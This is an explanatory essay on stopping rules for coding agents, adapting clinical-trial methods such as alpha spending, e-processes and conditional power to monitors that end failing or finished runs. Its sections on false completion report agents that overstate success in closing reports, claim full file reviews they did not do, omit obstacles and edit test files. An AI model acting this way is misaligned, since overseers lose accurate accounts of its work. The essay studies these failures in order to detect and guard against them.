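In the example above, with 42 patients per group and a useless treatment, chance alone produces a difference of 6 points or more in either direction one time in twenty. By the end of the trial, a difference of 3 points or more is equally rare. DeMets and Lan add that early in a trial, the patients may not be typical of later ones, few events have happened, and randomisation may not have balanced the groups. The lecture mentions that staff may still be misunderstanding the protocol. A z value allows for the small sample but not for these other problems.

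A high threshold for stopping early also adds few patients. The example trial would need 165 patients per group without interim looks, and it needs 168 with the three O'Brien–Fleming-type looks. A Pocock-type spending function would raise the number to 195, because it uses more of the alpha early and so requires stronger evidence at the end.

The choice of spending function can decide whether a trial stops. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes blood clots from the brain after a stroke. Its spending function allowed stopping at the first look if the one-sided p-value was below 0.0125. After 174 of the planned 690 patients, the p-value was 0.004, and the trial ended. That corresponds to a z of about 2.9, far below the 4.33 that the O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary requires at the same point. Investigators can also choose different boundaries for benefit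 and harm. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, which tested several COVID-19 drugs, required a z of 4.33 for benefit at the first look but only 2.37 for harm.

### Trials that stop early overstate the benefit

Even when the stopping boundary is right and the treatment works, a trial that stops early tends to overestimate how well it works. The University of Washington lecture explains this with a researcher who has two independent estimates of the same effect. If the first is very large, the researcher reports it alone, and otherwise averages it with the second. Low first estimates get averaged and very high ones don't, so the reported figure is too high on average. A trial with one interim look does the same with the first and second halves of its patients.

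In the four-look example, the true difference is 5 points, but a trial can stop halfway only if the observed difference is at least 6.4. About a quarter of trials stop there, and all of them overstate the benefit by at least 28%. Calculated from the same boundaries, their average estimate is about 7.7 points, which is more than 50% too high. The few trials that stop at the first look have estimates of at least 13.2 points. A stricter early boundary therefore makes mistaken early stops less common but increases the overstatement when a trial does stop early.

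The Brazilian stroke trial is at most a weak counterexample, because its final analysis added only 47 patients to the original 174, too few to reveal much exaggeration in the interim estimate. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a better outcome in the two groups, was 2.24 at the interim analysis and 2.28 in the final one.

The same selection affects a monitor that stops a coding agent the first time the estimated probability of failure passes 90%. The monitor will tend to stop runs when random error has pushed the estimate up. To measure how often stopped runs would have failed, someone has to let some of them continue and count the failures.

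### From four looks to every step

Pocock favoured a few widely spaced checks of the data, partly because statisticians and trial organisers were too busy to keep "a constant vigil over the data". A monitoring program can check at every step, and each step it waits before stopping a hopeless run costs money. But checking that often carries the risk of a wrong stop given in the table of repeated tests.

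For an agent's run, the hypothesis under test is that the run will succeed, and a type I error is a false stop. Suppose a monitor scores the run after each step and stops it if the score is among the worst 5% that successful runs receive at that step. If the scores were independent, a run that was going to succeed would have a 92% chance of being stopped within 50 steps. If the scores were correlated like the z values in a trial, the chance would be lower, but still more than three times the intended 5%. The correlation in real runs is probably somewhere between these two cases, so the monitor would stop far too many runs that were going to succeed.

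Stopping boundaries from clinical trials cannot be applied directly to coding agents, partly because they depend on the information fraction, which is the share of the planned data collected so far. An agent at step 20 may be nearly finished or barely started, so there is no way to tell how much alpha (the total allowed probability of a wrong stop) the monitor should have used by then.

The other reason is that a trial gets its new evidence from new patients. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues show that the usual calculations depend on each addition to the running total of results being independent of what came before. An agent's steps are not independent. If the agent misreads the cause of a bug at step 5, the next thirty edits may all follow from that mistake, and thirty low scores are then closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty. A monitor that rereads the whole history at each step makes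 the scores even more dependent on one another.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

E-processes, a more recent tool, don't require a planned number of looks or independent steps. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets after every step that the run will fail. The odds are set so that the game is fair if the run is going to succeed, meaning that the gambler's expected total after the next step equals the current total. The total can never fall below zero. If it grows large, that is evidence against the assumption that the run will succeed.

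An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. A test martingale is a sequence that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. An e-process is a sequence of e-values that never exceeds some test martingale.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the probability that such a sequence ever reaches 1/α to at most α if the hypothesis is true. For α of 5%, the threshold is 20. To see why, suppose the gambler leaves on reaching $20. The game is fair, so the average amount a gambler leaves with cannot exceed the $1 stake. If more than one gambler in twenty left with $20, the average would exceed $1 even if all the others lost everything. This holds for any number of bets, so a monitor can check after every step for as long as the run lasts.

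The best bets come from a density ratio, which is the probability of the scores so far among failing runs divided by their probability among successful runs. For example, suppose a monitor marks each step "good" or "bad", independently of the other steps. If 60% of steps in failing runs are bad, compared with 20% in successful runs, each bad step multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each good step multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The average multiplier for a successful run is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. Three bad steps in a row raise the ratio from 1 to 27 and stop the run. The sequence bad, bad, good, bad raises it to 13.5, so the run continues, but a bad step next would raise it to 40.5 and stop the run.

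With real scores, the ratio uses the probability of the whole sequence, so it can account for dependence between steps. If one bad step makes the next almost certain, the second hardly changes the ratio. Among all e-processes, the density ratio has the highest expected logarithmic growth when the run is failing, so it tends to reach the threshold soonest.

### How E-valuator sets its threshold

Nobody knows the exact probabilities for a real monitor. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, estimate the density ratio from past runs and then correct for errors in the estimate. Their method works with any monitor that scores each step. It requires a calibration set of completed runs, each with the monitor's scores and a record of whether the run succeeded, and it splits this set in half.

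They use the first half to train a simple classifier for each step number, which estimates the chance of failure from the scores up to that step. They then multiply the estimated odds of failure by the overall odds of success to get a density ratio. For an agent that succeeds in two runs out of three, the odds of success are 2 to 1. If the classifier estimates an 80% chance of failure, or odds of 4 to 1, the ratio is 8. The ratio reaches Ville's threshold of 20 when the estimated chance of failure is about 91%.

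Because the ratio is only an estimate, 20 may be the wrong threshold. So Sadhuka and colleagues take the successful runs from the second half, calculate the ratio at every step, and keep each run's highest value. A threshold wrongly stops a successful run exactly when the run's highest value exceeds it. Using the maximum therefore replaces an unknown number of checks with a single comparison per run. A threshold that 95% of these maxima fall below would give a false-stop rate of about 5%.

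A small calibration set might contain unusually easy runs, which would make the threshold too low. The method therefore also takes δ, the acceptable chance that the threshold's false-stop rate exceeds α. It sorts the maxima and picks the lowest one that keeps this chance at or below δ.

The smallest workable set follows from a short calculation. With n successful runs, the most cautious available threshold is the highest of their n maxima. It is too low only if all n fall below the true 95% point, which has a probability of 0.95 to the power n. For α and δ both at 0.05, this probability has to be no more than 0.05:

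n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

So the method needs at least 59 successful runs. With 58, it sets the threshold to infinity and never stops a run. With 59, it stops a run only if the ratio goes higher than it did in any of those 59. The method needs 93 successful runs before it can use the second-highest value as the threshold.

The 59 successful runs must all come from one half of the calibration set, so an agent that solves two tasks in three would need about 90 runs in that half and about 180 in all. The guarantee also allows a chance δ that the calibration set is unlucky, so the overall false-stop rate could be as high as α plus δ, or 10%. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues set α to nine tenths of the overall target and δ to the remaining tenth. For an overall rate of 5%, this split raises the minimum from 59 successful runs to 116.

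### What the experiments showed

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six question sets, none of which involved coding. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems, while HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro test general, medical and academic knowledge. Two of the three agents used tools, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The monitor was either Claude Haiku 3.5, which gave a probability of success after each tool call, or a model trained to score reasoning steps. The runs were short. On MATH, E-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps to stop a failing run at one setting, and its ratio often crossed the threshold after the first step.

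They compared it with four alternatives. The first stopped a run whenever the monitor's raw probability of success fell below α. The second did the same after recalibrating the scores so that, for example, runs scored at 30% succeeded 30% of the time. The third set a threshold on the raw scores with E-valuator's own procedure but without the density ratio. The last used the estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold. These are the reported results on HotpotQA with a permitted false-stop rate of 40%:

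| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, Ville-type threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw scores, E-valuator's threshold procedure | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator stayed within the limit on all six datasets and generally caught more failing runs than the other methods that did. The 40% setting is far looser than most users of a coding agent would want. The last row is also hard to compare with E-valuator's, because that method stayed below a third of the limit and would have caught more failing runs with a less strict threshold.

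Recalibrating the scores did not keep false stops within the limit. Sadhuka and colleagues explain why with an extreme example. In it, a monitor accurately gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. Out of 10,000 runs, about 50 successes come from the first group and 50 from the second. A rule that stops every run with less than a 1% chance of success stops about half the runs that would have succeeded, so its false-stop rate is about 50%, not 1%. The rule may still be sensible if runs are expensive.

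The token savings were modest. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens, and the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%, which is 86% of the original. The raw, recalibrated and thresholded scores needed more than 98% of the tokens to solve as many. But a user who skipped 16% of the problems at random would expect to do almost as well, using 84% of the tokens and keeping 84% of the correct answers. The best result that Sadhuka and colleagues report, 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens, is clearly better than skipping problems at random.

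### Where the guarantee breaks down

The guarantee holds even if the steps of a run depend on one another, but it requires the calibration runs to be independent. Sixty runs on the same bug, or on ten bugs in one repository, provide much less information than sixty runs on unrelated tasks, but the formula gives them the same weight.

New runs also have to resemble the calibration runs. Someone might calibrate a monitor on 30-step bug fixes and then use it on a 300-step migration. The longer run gives the ratio more opportunities to reach a high value by chance, and the highest values from short runs can't be used to predict how high it will go. For steps beyond those in its calibration runs, E-valuator reuses the last classifier it trained. StopLoss, a method for stopping coding agents early, used a threshold that failed when its developers applied it to a new benchmark.

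Software changes cause the same problem even when the tasks don't change. A new version of the agent's model may explore more before it edits, which an old monitor could score as aimlessness. Updating the monitor changes the scores directly, and a new scaffold can change what counts as a step. A coding tool may change its model several times in the years that a trial's protocol keeps a treatment fixed. After each change, the user needs another set of completed runs with known outcomes. These are harder to collect once the monitor is in use, because nobody can observe whether a stopped run would have succeeded. Letting a random sample of flagged runs finish would provide outcomes for those runs and show whether the false-stop rate had changed.

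### A simpler threshold does about as well

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (July 2026) asked whether this much complexity is necessary. Their alternative sets one threshold on the monitor's raw score and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below it. They choose the threshold from labelled past cases. One version keeps the average false-alarm rate within the limit, and a stricter version keeps the rate within the limit with high probability. They compared both versions with two forms of E-valuator, one using the 1/α threshold and the other the calibrated threshold.

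The first test used answers to MATH problems from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The form of E-valuator with the 1/α threshold exceeded its limit on Mistral when the permitted rate was 5% or 10%, settings a cautious user would likely choose. Ville's inequality applies to an exact ratio, and this one was an estimate. The other three methods stayed within their limits. The calibrated form of E-valuator and the stricter simple threshold caught about the same share of wrong answers.

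The simple thresholds raised alarms earlier, after about half of the answer. This comparison slightly favours them, because Schirmer and colleagues measured the delay only over the wrong answers each method caught. A method that also catches difficult cases, but catches them late, will have a longer average delay even if it is just as quick on the easy ones.

These results differ from those of Sadhuka and colleagues, whose single threshold on raw scores caught far fewer failures than E-valuator. The quality of the scores may explain the difference. On HotpotQA, the monitor ranked a random successful run above a random failing one only about 65% of the time, and combining many scores should help when each is that weak. Schirmer and colleagues' second test, on harmful conversations, fits this explanation. The simple thresholds did best when the monitor had been trained for the task, catching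 nearly all the harmful outputs. With a general-purpose safety model as the monitor, the calibrated form of E-valuator did best, but no method caught as many as 80%.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the trained scoring model with the probabilities that Mistral assigned to its own words, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. At a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, the share of wrong answers caught dropped from over 90% to around 50%, whichever method set the threshold. Better scores are therefore likely to improve a coding agent's monitor more than a more elaborate test would. A single calibrated threshold is a reasonable start, although it treats a low score at step 3 the same as one at step 300.

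## Stopping because the task is done

An agent can report that it is finished when its work is incorrect or fails the available checks, and those checks can pass incorrect work or reject correct work. These mismatches complicate a success stop, which looks easier to get right than a futility stop because someone can examine the finished work.

Suppose the three failing tests in the auth.ts job cover only password login, but the user also asked for expired sessions to be refused. An agent that fixes only password login will pass all three tests and report that the bug is gone, even though its patch doesn't refuse expired sessions. An agent can also make a correct first edit and then take another forty steps to check it.

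Researchers usually judge correctness with a benchmark's hidden tests, which the agent never sees. Those tests can also miss errors. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 484 wrong patches that passed the official tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. It counted a patch as wrong only if a script demonstrated the faulty behaviour. In the benchmark results that follow, "correct" means that the patch passed the hidden tests.

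### How early correct patches appear

To find the first correct patch in each run, *Termination Lag* used a program placed between the agent and the model to save the current patch after every step. After each run, the researchers ran the hidden tests on every distinct patch. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement could not affect its behaviour.

If the first correct patch appears at step F and the agent stops at step S, the termination lag is S − F steps, or (S − F)/S as a share of the run. If the patch appears at step 30 and the agent stops at step 48, the lag is 18 steps, or 37.5% of the run.

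The core experiments used two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. The table also includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The lag columns cover only runs that ended with a correct patch, while the other columns cover all runs that produced one at any point.

| Model and benchmark | First edit already correct | Median lag in steps | Median lag as share of run | Fix broke, then repaired | Fix broke, wrong at the end |
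|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 82% | 16 | 35% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 66% | 18 | 37% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 70% | 57 | 60% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48% | 56 | 54% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 80% | 6 | 36% | 8% | 4% |

The lowest share of correct first edits was 38%, from another open model, Seed-OSS, on the harder tasks of SWE-bench Pro. There the agent produced an average of 3.6 distinct patches, up to and including the first correct one.

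Agents should not always submit their first edit, because they would solve fewer tasks. The 82% for Qwen3-Coder applies only to runs that reached a correct patch, and the model solved 43.8% of the tasks in Verified. Its first edit was therefore correct in about 36% of all runs, so always submitting it would lower the share of tasks solved by roughly 8 percentage points. For Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual, the share would fall from 48% to about 25%.

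Most of the steps after the first correct patch go into checking. Running tests, writing new ones and building the project take up 48–63% of them, and reading files and reviewing changes another 15–29%. Further edits to the source code account for only 2–6%, except with Seed-OSS, where they reach 19%. Later edits by Laguna-XS.2 still broke 39% of the correct patches it reached on Multilingual. It repaired most of them, but 8% of the runs that had reached a correct patch ended with a wrong one. Keeping the first correct version would have raised its share of solved tasks from 48% to about 52%.

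### Why the later checking is not all waste

These figures are an upper limit on the savings from stopping at success, because only a rule that knew the hidden test results could achieve them. They also cannot show any benefit from continuing, because once a patch passes the hidden tests, further work can only leave its score unchanged or lower it.

Suppose an agent makes an edit and then runs ten checks. If the edit is right, the checks find nothing and all ten count as lag, but if it is wrong, the eighth check might expose the mistake. The agent cannot tell whether the edit is right when it makes it, so a rule that removes the checks after a correct edit would also remove the check that catches a wrong one.

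*Done, But Still Working* measured how much agents do after their own tests first pass, an event they can observe. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after that point, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80–87% of those runs, it submitted the patch it already had when the tests passed. A rule with perfect hindsight that could stop the agent only at a passing test would save at most 25% of the total cost. In SWE-agent, the same model kept working much longer, and such a rule would save at most 57%.

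The two-pass rule ends a run once the same patch has passed twice. On 386 new mini-SWE-agent runs, it cut the cost by 22.8% and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.0 percentage point. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 points, but the result was too uncertain to rule out a larger loss.

The loss from any such rule depends on three quantities:

change in share of tasks solved = −r × u × δ

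Here r is the share of runs the rule stops, u is the share of stopped runs whose patch would have changed later, and δ is the share of changed patches that would have gone from wrong to right, minus the share that would have gone from right to wrong. In SWE-agent, the loss from the two-pass rule is 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.028, or 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, δ was nearly the same, but only 10% of the stopped patches would have changed, and the loss across all runs was 0.3 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was negative because later edits broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised the share solved by 0.9 points. A team can measure r and u from its agent's ordinary runs, but it needs tasks with trustworthy tests to estimate δ. A value of δ from another agent may even have the wrong sign.

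The agent was a poor judge of whether it had finished. When asked at the first passing test whether it would submit, Qwen3.6-27B agreed in only 6–7% of 439 cases. Of the patches it wanted to keep working on, 61–72% were already correct. A fresh copy of the model, which saw only the bug report, the patch and the test output, was also too cautious and voted to continue on 160 of 272 correct patches. Stopping on its verdict saved 14.0%, compared with 20.8% for counting passes on the same runs.

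### Tests that pass on wrong patches

The opposite error is false completion. In the same experiments, about 30% of the runs that passed the agent's tests failed the hidden tests. When Qwen3.6-27B ran the test file that also held the hidden tests, 28% of the passing patches were wrong, compared with 40% when it ran other tests from the repository.

Letting the agent continue corrected only a minority of these errors. In mini-SWE-agent, 25–34% of the runs that passed a test did so with a wrong patch. The agent later repaired such a patch in only 2–6% of all runs that passed a test. In most cases, then, the agent lacked the evidence to detect the error, and more time would not have provided it.

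Tests that an agent writes for itself can be even weaker. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a model write tests for real bug reports and ran them on a fixed set of patches already labelled right or wrong. The tests accepted 68% of the right patches and 30% of the wrong ones. The median test contained no assertion, a line that makes a test fail when a result is wrong, so it could show only that the code ran without crashing.

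Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model by rewarding it for writing tests that caught deliberately broken versions of a patch. This greatly improved the tests, which accepted 80% of the right patches but still accepted 12.6% of the wrong ones.

### Reports that claim too much

A user who was away during the run may read only the agent's closing message. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 such reports from real development sessions with the records of the work, and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. Even a miscounted list of files counts as a false claim, so the 37% is not the share of tasks left unfinished.

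Yang and colleagues classified another 339 claims by how they went wrong, using conversations in which a user had objected and the agent had admitted the error. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often when it had done real work and tests had passed. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. In another, the agent reported that a plugin should now start normally after it passed a start-up test that used a stand-in for the real service, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a disputed claim.

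An agent's claim to have covered everything is especially hard for a user to check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models by giving them sets of files to review that fit in the context window. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's history. By this lenient measure, the agents skipped at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a full review, and in another 27% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. These rates are for reviews and may not apply to bug fixes, where a failing test can reveal an omission.

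Reports can also leave out why a task is unfinished. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two tests in which the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

A program can catch many false claims in an agent's report if it has the record of the run. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into separate claims and looks for evidence of each in the record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the researchers just asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. Because the detector compares the report with the run, it will not catch a wrong patch that the agent has described accurately.

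### Stopping when the agent is confident

In *EET* (experience-driven early termination), Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made an agent's confidence more useful for deciding when to stop. They ran each agent on 207 older tasks and kept short summaries of the successful runs, covering the problem, the main steps and the reasons for trusting the patch. For each new task, the scaffold finds the past task with the most similar description and, if the match is close enough, gives the agent that task's summary. After every code edit and test run, the model rates its confidence in the patch from 0 to 100, and the run stops if the rating exceeds 90.

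Some agents write several candidate patches and then choose one. For these agents, EET also rates each finished candidate and stops producing more if the rating is above 90 or, as a futility stop, below 40.

Guo and colleagues tested three agents, each with two models, on SWE-bench Verified. Costs fell by 19–55% (32% on average), and the share of tasks solved never fell by more than 0.2 points. They also tested early stopping and the past examples separately on one agent. The share of tasks solved was 10.4 points lower with only early stopping, and the agent cost 3.1% more than the original with only the examples.

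Much of the saving came from skipping whole candidate patches and shortening failed runs, rather than from ending successful runs sooner. Agents that could skip candidate patches saved the most, while mini-SWE-agent, which writes only one patch, saved 19%. When mini-SWE-agent used DeepSeek-V3.2, the number of model calls fell from 61.7 to 58.9 on solved tasks and from 79.5 to 68.7 on unsolved ones.

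The confidence ratings separated good patches from bad ones fairly well. Patches rated below 40 passed the hidden tests 9–14% of the time, and those rated above 90 passed 64–93% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Guo and colleagues call this well calibrated, but in the worst case more than a third of the patches rated above 90 failed. In tuning runs on 100 tasks, lowering the confidence threshold from 90 to 80 cut the share solved from 24% to 12%.

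### Stopping when the output stops changing

A program can also stop a loop when new rounds no longer change the answer. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested this with one model that drafts an answer and another that criticises it. The program turns each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It measures the distance between consecutive drafts as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The loop ends after two consecutive distances below 0.06, or after six rounds.

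When the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop ended with the fourth draft. On 60 HotpotQA questions, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, and its average quality score was 0.004 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

Always returning the first draft did better, though, saving 86% of the tokens and scoring 0.030 higher than six rounds. Choosing the best draft of each answer with hindsight would have added 0.115. The rule detected that the drafts had settled but could not identify the best one.

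Shrivastava did not test the method on code, where embedding distance is a poor guide because changing `<` to `<=` can fix a bug while barely moving the embedding. A scaffold can instead check whether the patch has changed at all, but an unchanged patch can still be wrong. Mohsin and colleagues had an agent audit its own patch up to three times. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code, although the final patches solved only 36.8% of the 500 tasks. A single attempt without audits solved 37.8% and used less than a quarter as many steps. An unchanged patch shows that the agent has run out of changes to make, which is a reason to stop spending money on it but not to label the task complete.

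### Why repeating a check adds little

The comparison with clinical trials only partly holds here. A trial adds new patients between analyses, but rerunning tests on unchanged code is more like analysing the same patients again. Unless the tests behave randomly, they will give the same result and still miss anything they don't cover. Tests are also only a proxy for what the user wants, and proxies have misled doctors too, as in a heart trial where the measured sign improved while more patients died.

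Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters. Take some invented numbers. An agent's patches are right 60% of the time before any check. The agent's own tests pass 95% of right patches and 40% of wrong ones. After a pass, the probability that the patch is right is

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40) = 0.57 / 0.73 = 0.78

Suppose we add an independent check that passes 90% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones. Independent means that a wrong patch that passed the agent's tests is no more likely to pass this check than any other wrong patch, and the same holds for right patches. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patches.

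| | Right patches | Wrong patches | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Pass the agent's own tests | 570 | 160 | 78% |
| Pass the same tests again | 570 | 160 | 78% |
| Also pass the independent check | 513 | 32 | 94% |

Someone who treated the repeated run as new evidence would calculate an 89% chance that the patch is correct after two passes and 95% after three, but the true figure is still 78%. The independent check removes 128 of the 160 wrong patches, but it also rejects 57 correct ones, and the agent will waste some effort on those.

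The rates Mohsin and colleagues measured give similar figures. From the same starting point of 60%, passing the untrained model's tests raises the probability to 77%, and passing the trained model's tests raises it to 90%.

Full independence is hard to get. If the second checker misreads the bug report as the agent did, it might pass 60% of the wrong patches that reach it instead of 20%, which would lower the final probability from 94% to 84%. *ExecCritic* (2026) reduces this problem by having a separate agent write the tests without seeing the attempted repair, then keeping those tests fixed while the repair agent revises its code. With both agents specially trained, the system solved 72.6% of SWE-bench Verified, 11.4 points more than the original agent without these tests. *ExecCritic* also acknowledges that the two agents can still misread the issue in the same way, and that poor tests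 can make the repair worse.

Waiting for more passes did help in *Done, But Still Working*. In SWE-agent, stopping at the first pass lost 5.4 points, almost twice as much as stopping at the second. Waiting probably helped because the agent kept looking for problems between passes. If the same patch passes again, it has also survived that search, which is more informative than the repeated test result.

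### A rule for accepting work as complete

This evidence supports a completion rule with four conditions:

- Every requirement in the request has its own evidence, gathered after the last edit that could affect it.
- The tests that decide the matter are ones the agent cannot edit.
- At least one check comes from outside the agent's own run.
- The scaffold saves each version that passes, and it delivers a version that met the other conditions.

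In the auth.ts job, the user would list two requirements: password login works, and the program rejects expired sessions. The three existing tests cover only the first, so the scaffold could not accept the task as done until something tested the second. Codex already instructs its model to do this kind of audit, but a scaffold can enforce it by keeping the task open until every requirement has a result.

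An agent can still write tests when it can't change the ones that decide whether its task is done. The untrained model in Mohsin and colleagues' experiments edited test files in 30% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified, and some of those edits were probably useful additions. The scaffold can let the agent add any tests and then run the final check with a protected copy of the originals.

The outside check could be a test written from the request by someone who has not seen the patch, a review by a different model, or a person trying the feature. A test for a bug fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new, so the scaffold should run it on both. A test that passes on both does not show whether the bug is gone. When Mohsin and colleagues removed this comparison from a system that searches for repairs, the share of tasks solved fell from 52.8% to 47.4%.

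Saving versions has the weakest support of the four. *Done, But Still Working* tested submitting the last version that had passed the agent's tests whenever a later edit had not passed them. This gained at most 0.4 points with Qwen3.6-27B but 2.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Still, saving a version takes almost no resources and gives the user something usable if the run exhausts its budget halfway through an edit.

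The rule also needs a limit on attempts. Suppose the outside check passes 20% of wrong patches, and the agent submits five different wrong patches with independent chances of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This is another form of the problem of repeated looks, and an agent that can resubmit indefinitely will probably get a wrong patch accepted eventually. After two or three rejections, the scaffold should bring in a new check or a person. The agent should also be allowed to end the run by reporting that it is blocked, so that it doesn't have to claim success to stop.

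## How clinical trials stop for futility

If a coding agent hasn't produced a finished patch, the scaffold has nothing to accept or reject, so anyone who ends the run as hopeless is relying on a forecast. Trial statisticians calculate such forecasts from the results so far, the benefit the investigators hope to detect, and the number of patients they plan to treat. The investigators choose the last two before the first patient joins. Most of the disagreement about futility rules is over how long to keep assuming the hoped-for benefit when early results are disappointing.

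### Two kinds of futility

A trial can be futile because it cannot answer its question or because the answer is likely to be "no". Ortega‐Villa and colleagues call the first kind operational futility. Their example is ACTIV-4B, which tested anti-clotting drugs in COVID-19 patients who were not in hospital. The investigators expected 4–8% of untreated patients to die, have a clot, heart attack or stroke, or go to hospital with heart or lung trouble. At that rate, 558 patients would have had between 22 and 45 such events. After 558 patients had started treatment, five had occurred across four treatment groups. The trial stopped without establishing whether the drugs work.

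AIDSVAX, an HIV vaccine, failed in the other way, in that its trial gave a clear but disappointing answer. The trial followed 5,108 men and 309 women at high risk of infection and found an efficacy of 6%, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.59).

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues therefore recommend asking whether a null result (one that is not statistically significant) is likely, and whether it would still be informative. Most futility methods address only the first question. To answer the second, Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recalculate the trial's power, which is its chance of reaching significance if the treatment works as planned. Power depends partly on things the investigators had to guess, such as how much patients vary. In the earlier example with 168 patients per group, the investigators assumed a standard deviation of 14 points. If it turned out to be 20, the power would fall from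 90% to a little over 60%, and a null result would no longer be very informative.

When a null result is likely, investigators have little reason to continue if the recalculated power is low, but they may have a reason to finish if it is still high. For example, if doctors already prescribe the treatment, a convincing negative result might persuade them to stop prescribing it.

### Deriving conditional power

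Conditional power is the chance that a trial will end with a significant benefit, given its results so far. The derivation is simplest if each patient tries both treatments and the investigators record the difference, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Let Sₙ be the sum of the differences after n of the N planned patients. The z value at the end of the trial is the sum for all N patients divided by √N, and it splits into a known part and an unknown part:

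final z = Sₙ/√N + (S_N − Sₙ)/√N

The known part is called the B-value. If t = n/N is the information fraction, the B-value equals √t times the current z. The unknown part comes entirely from future patients, so it is independent of the results so far. It has a normal distribution with mean θ(1 − t) and variance 1 − t, where θ is the final z that such a trial would reach on average. The result is significant if the final z exceeds 1.96, so

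conditional power = Φ( (B + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

The formula also holds approximately for survival trials and for trials that compare two groups of patients.

A trial that is halfway through with a current z of 0.3 has a B-value of 0.3 × √0.5 = 0.212. The forecast of the final result then depends on θ, whose true value is unknown. If the investigators designed the trial to have 85% power, the benefit they planned for corresponds to a θ of 3.00. If they extrapolate from the patients so far, their estimate of θ is 0.212/0.5 = 0.424.

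| Assumption about future patients | θ | Expected final z | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|---|
| They benefit as planned | 3.00 | 1.71 | 36% |
| The current trend continues | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1% |

The same data can make the trial look worth continuing or almost certainly lost, depending on the assumed effect. The current trend is based on observed results, but half a trial gives an imprecise estimate of θ. The standard error is 1/√t, or 1.41, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.3 to 3.2 and includes the planned value. Projecting the trend also counts any bad luck twice, in the B-value and in the forecast for patients not yet enrolled.

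### Stopping when conditional power falls too low

Stochastic curtailment stops a trial when its conditional power falls to a threshold Γ, usually 0.2 or less. This will sometimes stop a trial of a drug that works, which raises the false-negative (type II error) rate. If statisticians calculate conditional power using the planned effect, monitoring raises that rate from β to at most β/(1 − Γ), no matter how often they check the data.

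Suppose 1,000 trials test a drug that works exactly as planned, each with 90% power. Without monitoring, 100 of them fail. Now suppose a statistician recalculates each trial's conditional power continuously and stops the trial the moment it falls to 20% (Γ = 0.2). All 100 failures pass through 20% on their way to zero, so the rule stops every one. It also stops some trials that would have succeeded. By the definition of conditional power, these are 20% of the trials stopped. The 100 failures are the other 80%, so the rule stops 125 trials in all. Power drops from 90% to 87.5%, and it hardly drops at all with the handful of looks at the data that a real trial has.

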